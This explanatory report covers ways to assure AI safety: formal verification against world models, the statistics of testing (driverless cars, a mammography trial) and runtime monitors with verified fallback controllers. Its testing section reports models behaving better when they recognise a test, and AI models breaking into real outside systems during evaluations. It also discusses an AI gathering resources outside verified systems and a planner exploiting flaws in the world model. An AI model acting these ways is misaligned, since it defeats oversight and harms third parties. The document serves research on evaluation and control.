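As a simplified example, suppose a reservoir holds 60 million cubic metres and must never hold more than 70 million. According to the world model, up to 8 million can flow in each day, at any time of day. The AI proposes to release 3 million a day. In the worst case, all of the first day's inflow arrives before any release and the reservoir reaches 68 million, so the verifier approves the plan for one day. But the second day could start at 65 million and reach 73 million, so the verifier cannot approve the plan for two days. The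 AI has to propose a larger release or submit a new plan the next morning, when the actual level is known.

The verifier needs only the plan, the starting volume and the limits on inflow. It would do the same calculation if an engineer had written the plan. The example also shows why short plans are easier to approve. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

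They support this approach with an analogy to chess. The rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well, and a world model may similarly be easier to understand than a capable AI. They accept that whether this holds is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ between domains. Chess is a favourable case, because people invented the rules and can write them all down.

The approach also works best when an output has a direct, measurable effect. Opening a sluice gate releases a known amount of water, but advice affects the world only through the people who read it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a set of ways each person might behave, all of which the verifier could check. This is over-approximation, and it has the same drawback as assuming that any pedestrian may step off the kerb at any moment. If readers may respond to advice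 in any way, almost any advice could lead to harm, and the verifier will approve very little.

### How model error limits the guarantee

Suppose a proof shows that, within the world model, the probability of harm is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. If we assume the worst, which is that any such omission leads to harm, the overall bound is:

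0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This is about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure in the proof. A stronger proof that lowered the bound within the model to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 1%, whereas halving the chance of an omission would halve the total.

Assuming the worst may be too pessimistic. If an omission leads to harm only one time in ten, the total is about 0.1%. But the proof provides no evidence for the "one in ten" or the original 1%. For the dam, these figures depend on whether, for example, the engineers considered a landslide into the reservoir, or a gauge that shows 60 million cubic metres when the true volume is 66 million. Someone has to compare the model with the real valley to find out, so the assurance is limited by how well people have validated the model.

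Small chances of error also add up when a system acts repeatedly. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps in the model, the policy is safe for those steps in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 96.4% for 365 steps and 41.6% for 8,760 steps, the number of hours in a year.

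Both calculations assume that the AI's choices do not make the model's errors more likely to matter. This may be false if the AI searches for the cheapest plan the verifier will accept. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, and the model wrongly classes ten of them as safe. A plan chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of these. But if those ten are the cheapest, because they skip a precaution the model does not show to be necessary, the AI will always choose one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with specifications under Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

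### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, doubts that anyone can write an adequate world model. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, predictions would need data about the starting state of the world that nobody has. Dickson also argues that proofs about physical and social harm are unlike proofs about code, where engineers can define everything exactly.

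Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, disagrees about the rules. He says the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits, which experiments and theory connect to those laws. Critics reply that engineers usually rely on approximations that suit a particular problem, fit them to measurements and add a safety margin. Someone who knew only the fundamental laws would have little hope of predicting how water freezes under high pressure.

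The critics seem right about where engineering models come from, but such models can still be good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Omohundro's reply therefore works fairly well for bridges and dams, where engineers choose the design and can make it stronger than the model requires. However, 0.4% is one bridge in 250, far more than one in a million.

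The defenders largely concede the point about missing data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from observations and allowing cautiously for uncertainty. This is realistic for a reservoir, where a gauge and an upper limit on inflow provide most of the data needed, but much less realistic for a human body.

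DNA synthesis shows how much the difficulty of a proof depends on the property chosen. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises requiring a formal proof that synthesised DNA is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not even know what all the DNA in humans is. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. To prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, engineers need a model of the machine but not of the human body. The proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

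An engineer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows by analysing that program. To prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, the engineer would also need a model of the database, including the bug, and of every other system the program might contact. Omohundro proposes instead to design those other systems so that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break them. This works for systems that their owners can rebuild, but it does not stop an AI from hiding and gathering resources outside the verified systems, which Omohundro accepts is potentially a huge issue.

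Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. This makes the guarantee more accurate, but in a poorly understood domain it may be too weak to use.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This does not follow so easily, because a planner needs only one route that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant consequence. The argument also does not apply to accidents, which an AI can cause without predicting anything accurately.

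Their most convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write world models, even imperfect ones. But it does not show that anyone can write one good enough to prove that a chatbot's advice or an economic policy will do no harm, so Dickson's objections still stand in those domains.

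### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its director. It has been running since mid-2024. According to Ammann in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI does.

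In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the imminent selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, and moved the £18 million set aside for this work to mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that the change was also made because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

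These reasons differ from the critics' objections, and ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Still, the new plan starts with cybersecurity problems, for which a world model is easier to write. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use such connections in place of dedicated wires.

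Ammann cites an earlier success in this area, the HACMS programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA hopes that AI will make such proofs practical for larger systems.

As the tools improve, ARIA wants to move on to "cyber-physical" systems, in which software interacts with physical processes, for example in energy, transport and medical devices. In some cases it aims to certify a main controller together with a monitor and a backup controller. The thesis makes more cautious claims about scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, for which Ammann suggests that verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This would be a much weaker result than the one originally proposed, because a consistent model can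 still make wrong predictions.

The new thesis also puts more weight on what a proof leaves open. ARIA is funding tools that help people check specifications by finding hidden assumptions and unusual cases. A regulator who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Verifying the systems around the model

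A trained model runs on chips, operating systems and network equipment. People designed these parts for stated purposes, so engineers can often specify what each part should do without defining harm or modelling society.

Suppose a company wants to prevent the theft of a model whose parameters take up one terabyte. Theft would be hard to define in a formula, but engineers could build a device that limits traffic out of the data centre to 5 gigabytes a day, and prove that it enforces the limit. Sending out the uncompressed parameters would then take at least 200 days, whether the thief was a hacker, an employee or the model itself. The proof works for any model because it is about the device. The 200-day minimum assumes that all traffic passes through the device and that nobody carries the parameters out of the building on a disk.

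Such proofs are attractive when attackers may be more inventive than defenders. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that formal verification can rule out many kinds of attack without anyone anticipating the specific method. In the example, it does not matter how the thief takes over the servers, as long as the device keeps working.

Cloud companies already verify some of this infrastructure. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes a tool that automatically checks Rust programs against a mathematical specification. Amazon has used the tool to prove that key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which helps keep customers' virtual machines separate on shared servers, are correct.

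Older code is a bigger problem, because critical infrastructure relies on millions of lines of C that nobody has verified. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project with the company Math, Inc. to test AI-assisted verification on real infrastructure code. The research organisation RAND conceived and funded the project. Galois expects AI to reduce the work from person-years to person-days, though the project is meant to find out whether this works at scale. Verification is also becoming more urgent because, as Anthropic points out, AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs.

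RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a heavily protected data centre for running AI models. The design keeps features to a minimum and uses formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. RAND considers it possible with proven technology, but connectivity would be limited, software fixed and physical access restricted. It therefore recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

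Security experts consider formal verification important, but they rank other measures higher. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities* (2026) and refined the results at a workshop, with more than 20 leaders and experts contributing overall. Formal verification of security properties, such as a guarantee that an AI cannot send out data without permission, ranked ninth in importance. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's parameters while it runs, ranked fourth. Formal verification was not among the top six areas for cost-effectiveness.

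The group was small, so the exact ranks do not mean much. Co-author Everett Smith also co-founded a company that could benefit from the recommendation on formal verification. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and independent reviewers checked whether such interests had influenced the recommendations.

Verified infrastructure can still fail if the hardware does not behave as the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values, even though no instruction wrote to them.

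Securing the infrastructure does not make a model's answers safe either. A chatbot could give a suicidal user the reply meant for a nurse even if the operating system, the network and the traffic limit all worked as specified.

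## How much can testing before deployment show?

When engineers cannot prove a property, they can run the system many times and count its failures. A person can check a photograph for pedestrians the network missed, so testers do not need to define a pedestrian in pixels. How much the results show about untested cases depends on how many cases the testers ran and how they chose them.

### Three divided by n

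Suppose a system fails in any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that n trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After n trials without a failure, testers can ask how large p could be before such a clean result would have been surprising. If "surprising" means a probability of 5%, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, which gives

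p ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%, and a thousand show that it is below about 0.3%. The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this particular system is below the bound. If the true rate were 3/n or more, at most one in 20 series of n trials would end without a failure.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The bound does not depend on the system's complexity. A thousand trials without a failure give the same bound for a thermostat as for a network with a billion parameters, so testing remains possible when a system is too complex for proof. But testers need ten times as many trials to make the bound ten times lower.

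### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* why this requirement is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly for 30 years, a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

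Setting 3/n equal to one in a billion gives n = 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, engineers would need 34 years without a single failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for flight computers and examined several ways around it.

One way to shorten testing is to run it faster than real time. This works for a system that acts rarely, because testers can skip the time between inputs. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days, even for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so this method saves little time. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which may take longer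 than producing it.

Engineers can also estimate a program's reliability from its debugging history. They fix each fault as it appears, plot how the time between failures grows, and extend the curve. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

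A third way is to build several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Engineers could calculate this by testing each version separately and multiplying the failure rates, but the result would be wrong if the versions shared a weakness. If they really failed together once in ten million hours, the estimate would be off by a factor of a thousand, yet a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same worry applies to learned components, since two networks trained on the same photographs may well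 miss the same pedestrian.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what testers should expect next. If they know nothing else about a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Someone with good reasons to trust the design can start with more confidence in it. But to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the typical time to failure is a million hours, they would essentially have to believe that before the test began.

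It might be reasonable to believe that a small program with a simple design may be perfect, but this is much harder to justify for a trained network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that engineers can sometimes argue this for a conventional program, but that failures of learned models are too easy to find for the same argument to hold.

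### How many miles for a driverless car?

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

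The first row of the table gives the distance for this question. The others are for harder ones.

| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

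The second row is so much larger because precision depends on the number of failures seen. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would need even more miles. The third row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Detecting a 5% improvement instead of a 20% one would take 215 billion miles, while detecting a very large improvement would take far fewer.

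Road injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test fleet can produce useful evidence about injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that researchers might not be able to measure the risk of death accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the road.

### What the driverless record settles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and gives more weight to the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

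| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. All three rows count crashes regardless of fault.

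For single cities, the evidence is sometimes weaker. Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury or death in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. The 3/n bound is therefore 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same record. In Los Angeles, with no such crash in 67.1 million miles, the bound is 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15, so that city's data are enough by themselves to support a lower rate than that of human drivers. These counts could still rise slightly, because the company lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

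An independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar overall result. Researchers at IIHS, a US road safety institute, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

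Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Its mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over 275 million miles. Waymo does not count fatal crashes separately in its comparison, and it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

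The comparison also leaves out motorways, because the cars have driven few miles on them. None of the cities gets much snow. The comparison pools all the software versions the company has used. Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), points out that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

### Getting more from each test

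Ordinary driving rarely produces dangerous situations, so engineers look for tests that yield more information per mile, usually starting with simulation. A computer model of a street generates the car's sensor inputs and calculates how the car's actions change the scene. Engineers can run thousands of encounters in parallel, including ones too dangerous to stage. They assume that the simulated street resembles the real one in every respect that affects whether the car fails.

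Test results also depend on which encounters are chosen. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of crash that people have, but it cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, because the sample included none.

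Scenario languages such as Scenic, which is used with the VERIFAI toolkit, let engineers describe many related situations in a short program. For example, a van is parked 10 to 30 metres ahead, and a child comes out from behind it at 1 to 4 metres a second. The computer draws a value from each range for every run. Other people can read the program and challenge its assumptions, such as the child's top speed. However, the tests cover only situations that somebody thought to describe, and a failure rate calculated from them is realistic only if the values are drawn with realistic probabilities.

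To find failures quickly, engineers often search for them instead of sampling at random. In the braking example, a program could record the smallest distance between the car and the child in each run. It would then adjust the child's speed and starting time to make that distance smaller, until the car hits the child or the program runs out of time. Engineers call this falsification. It assumes that near misses lead towards collisions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often lacks this kind of continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some stress gets too high. For example, a network might detect people in every shade of grey coat but miss a person in a patterned coat.

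Search results also don't measure failure rates. If a search produces 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, it doesn't follow that the car would crash on 5% of trips, because the search was designed to find collisions. A search that produces none doesn't justify using the 3/n bound, since the runs were not a random sample. Finding no collisions is still encouraging, and Bensalem and colleagues recommend attempting formal verification only after a search has stopped finding errors.

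Importance sampling combines deliberate choice with a valid estimate of the failure rate. Testers make dangerous situations more common in the simulation than on the road, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If f(x) is the probability of a situation x in real use and g(x) its probability in the simulation, each failure counts as

f(x) / g(x)

Suppose a child runs out on one trip in 10,000, but engineers make this happen in 500 of 1,000 simulated trips, and the car fails in ten of those 500. Each failure is weighted by the child's real frequency divided by the simulated one, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or two per million trips. Engineers simulating ordinary trips would have needed about five million runs to see ten such failures.

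The car did not fail in any of the other 500 trips, so they add nothing to the estimate. But 500 trips without a failure only show a failure rate below 0.6%, which is 3,000 times the estimate. Importance sampling saves work if the engineers are right about where the danger lies, but it can make the car look safer than it is if the car also fails in situations they considered harmless. They also need to know f(x), which here means how often children run out.

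Statistical model checking applies sampling to the formal question of whether S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. The property Φ is still a temporal logic formula, but instead of visiting every state, the tool generates random runs of the model, checks the formula on each and estimates the probability that a run satisfies it. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate this probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, so the method avoids state explosion, although each run of a large model takes longer.

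A statistical tool needs a probability for every uncertain choice in the model. For the two processes that share a printer, the model checker covered every order in which the operating system might run them. A statistical tool would need the probability of each order, and it could easily miss the fault if the order that causes it is rare. Each run also has to end, so the tool cannot test directly whether something eventually happens. To show that violations occur in fewer than one run in a million, it would need about three million runs without a violation.

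### When the bound no longer holds

The 3/n bound rests on the assumption that the trials are independent random draws from the situations in which people will use the system. Bensalem and colleagues write the failure probability of a network N as

Σ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x)

Here f(x) is the correct answer for input x, and the bracket equals 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. O(x) is the "operational profile", the probability that x comes up in use. A network's failure rate therefore depends on the operational profile.

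Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose a system correctly classifies all 10,000 images in a test set, and the images come from 50 drives. If the images were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But images from one drive share the same weather, streets and camera. In the worst case, each drive amounts to a single trial, and the bound is about 3/50, or 6%.

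Developers can also weaken a test by using it repeatedly. If a system's true failure rate is 3/n, it has a 5% chance of passing n trials by luck. If developers test 20 versions with this failure rate and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A clean result for the version they release then means very little unless they repeat the test with fresh data.

Distribution shift changes O(x). *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a model's error on a test set from its error in use. Developers usually take training and test data from the same source, so the test measures the model's error on data similar to its training data. Suppose a car completes 3,000 trials without failing, 30 of them in rain. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for this mixture of weather, but 3/30, or 10%, for rain alone. In a city where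 it rains on half of all trips, the same trials support only a bound of about 5%. Engineers can try to detect such shifts once the car is in use, but before release they have to predict the weather its users will drive in.

More simulator runs reduce uncertainty about the system's behavior on the simulated street, but they do not reduce the difference between that street and a real one. If the simulator does not reproduce low sun shining into the camera, a billion runs provide no evidence about how the system handles it. As with any world model, someone has to compare the simulator with reality, for example by staging some of the same encounters on a test track.

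### Trials with real users

Counting crashes checks a car against one requirement, and validation means checking whether that requirement was the right one. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from driving on the state's motorways without a human driver. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone six days earlier, and another had tried to get round police cars that were slowing the traffic. According to Sataua, the company said nobody was hurt and nothing collided. Even if the comparison had included motorways, these events would have added nothing to the crash rates. The authorities also expect a car to stay out of areas where people may be working on the road. They had imposed restrictions after similar events in May, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes them as citing "recurring incursions" despite the company's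 corrections.

Randomised trials are a well-established way in medicine to find out whether something helps the people it is meant for. Chance decides who gets the new treatment and who gets the usual one, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested AI support for breast cancer screening this way. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk first, and most mammograms then went to a single radiologist.

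*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the trial's full results. Radiologists who used the AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms than those pairs did. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer, a cancer news and education site.

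A benchmark of old mammograms with known diagnoses could have shown how well the software recognises cancer in those images, but not how radiologists respond to its advice. They might trust it too much and miss cancers they would otherwise have found, or ignore it and gain nothing. The trial tested the whole procedure: the software, the radiologists and the rule that assigned mammograms to them.

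The trial could also count interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next appointment. These cancers matter because they have grown unnoticed since the last screening. A benchmark can include them only if somebody followed the women afterwards. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the true reduction could be zero.

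Even a trial of this size tests only one product in one country's screening programme, and clinics elsewhere may have different equipment, patients and radiologists. The results above also concern detection, and finding more cancers does not necessarily mean that fewer women die.

### Models whose uses nobody can list

The mammography software has one task, and its developers know what its inputs look like. People use a general-purpose language model to write programs, discuss an illness or run a small business, and they find new uses after its release. Nobody can write down O(x) for such a model. Developers can sample conversations with an older model, but people will ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the older one.

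Even with a perfect sample, a million test questions without a dangerous reply would show only that the rate of such replies is below three per million. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could still give nearly 300 dangerous replies a day. Somebody would also have to judge the million test replies, and as with the painkiller question, whether a reply is dangerous may depend on who is asking.

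A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested. Its instructions may contain clues, whereas a car's vision network has no information about why it is being shown a photograph. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 1,000 tests and causes no harm in any. Only 100 trials then show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm in such situations rises from 0.3% to 3%. More tests of the same kind help only if the model sometimes fails to recognise them, and testers rarely know exactly how often it fails.

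Conversely, a model may mistake a real situation for an exercise. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario to test whether the model attacked because it mistook its target for part of the test. In some replays, researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked about such an attack separately, the model often described it as harmful.

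The replay makes the innocent explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. The separate questions are easier to interpret. Asking the model only whether the attack was wrong would often have produced a reassuring answer that poorly predicted what the model did. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone therefore does not show whether their behaviour improved or they recognised the replay as a test.

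Anthropic's own tests had gone wrong in a related way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In formal verification terms, the testers' environment model, E, was false. They assumed that E contained only simulated targets, and based every judgement about which actions were safe to allow on that assumption.

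The error does not fully excuse the models. Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

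Engineers don't need to understand a model to check whether its test machine can reach the internet, because this is an ordinary networking question, as it is for a device that limits traffic out of a data centre. Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, because many AI agents work online. To learn how a model behaves online, testers then have to simulate the internet, and a capable model may notice the simulation.

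## What can be checked while the system is in use?

Once a system is in use, engineers can observe the situations it meets instead of having to predict them. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system against a stated property and reports or stops violations. Runtime verification is the branch of formal methods that builds such monitors from formulas, so each verdict has an exact meaning.

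### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor checks the same kind of property as a model checker, but only on a single run, as it happens. In the printer example, where two processes must never print at once, a monitor that reads the run II, CI, CC, PC, PP reports a violation at the fifth state.

Before then it cannot report that the property holds, because the next step might violate it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

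- **True**: every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property.
- **False**: no possible continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive**: the outcome still depends on what happens next.

One procedure turns a temporal logic formula into the smallest possible monitor for it. Once the monitor reaches a final verdict, later events cannot change it.

The possible verdicts depend on the property. The only conclusive verdict the monitor can return is "false" for the printer's safety property and "true" for F p₁ ("process 1 eventually prints"). For G (c₁ → F p₁), the requirement that a process which has checked the printer eventually gets to print, every verdict is inconclusive, because a waiting process may still get its turn and one that has just printed may later wait forever. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) notes that monitors can handle only some of the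 properties that model checkers can. Engineers can make this requirement checkable by replacing "eventually" with a deadline, such as 30 seconds, because a finite run can violate a deadline. They then have to choose a time limit, which the original property didn't specify.

A monitor that gives the earliest possible verdict should return "false" for a contradictory specification before anything has happened, because no run can satisfy it. To do this, a tool has to work out whether any continuation could satisfy the specification. For most logics, this is harder than model checking, according to *Temporal Runtime Verification using Monadic Difference Logic* (2007). For ordinary temporal logic, a tool can do this work in advance, so the finished monitor only has to look up each event in a table.

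The main advantage of monitoring is that it needs no model of the system or its surroundings. The thermostat proof did not cover an open window, but a monitor connected to an accurate thermometer would report 16° whatever the cause. Programs can also differ from their models, so Leucker recommends using runtime verification, which checks what the program actually does, alongside model checking and theorem proving.

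*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a project that combined the two for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, including where the gripper should touch the object and how much force it should use. They checked the design with a program verifier, then ran monitors in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors caught faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose. Some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

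Monitoring has two disadvantages compared with proof. A monitor's verdict covers only the run it has observed, so years without an alarm, like passed tests, don't rule out the printer fault. The verdict may also come too late, since both processes are already printing when the printer monitor reports PP.

### A simple controller in reserve

A monitor can prevent harm only if it triggers an action in time. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this with three parts. A complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the system. A simple controller, which engineers can verify, performs less well but keeps the system safe. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777,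 which had a sophisticated new main flight controller and a backup that used the control laws of the older 747.

The complex controller can be a neural network. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at up to 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller only applies the brakes, which take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 metres per second squared. This is a faster car with gentler brakes than in the earlier pedestrian example. To stop, it needs

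20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

Under this example's assumptions, the switch must therefore act while the obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. A monitor that checks only whether the car keeps two metres from every object would act too late, because a car about to break that rule at full speed can no longer stop. The switch must check the stricter condition that the car can still stop in time.

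| Change to the example | The fallback must act at |
|---|---|
| None | 50 m |
| The switch checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds | 52 m |
| The car travels at 25 m/s | 75 m |
| A wet road limits braking to 3 m/s² | 77 m |

The proof for the second row is short. If the obstacle is more than 52 metres away at one check, it is still more than 50 metres away at the next, so braking can wait until then. At the first check where the distance is 52 metres or less, the fallback applies the brakes, and the car stops in time. The proof relies on only one fact about the learned controller, its speed limit of 20 metres a second, which a simple limiter can enforce.

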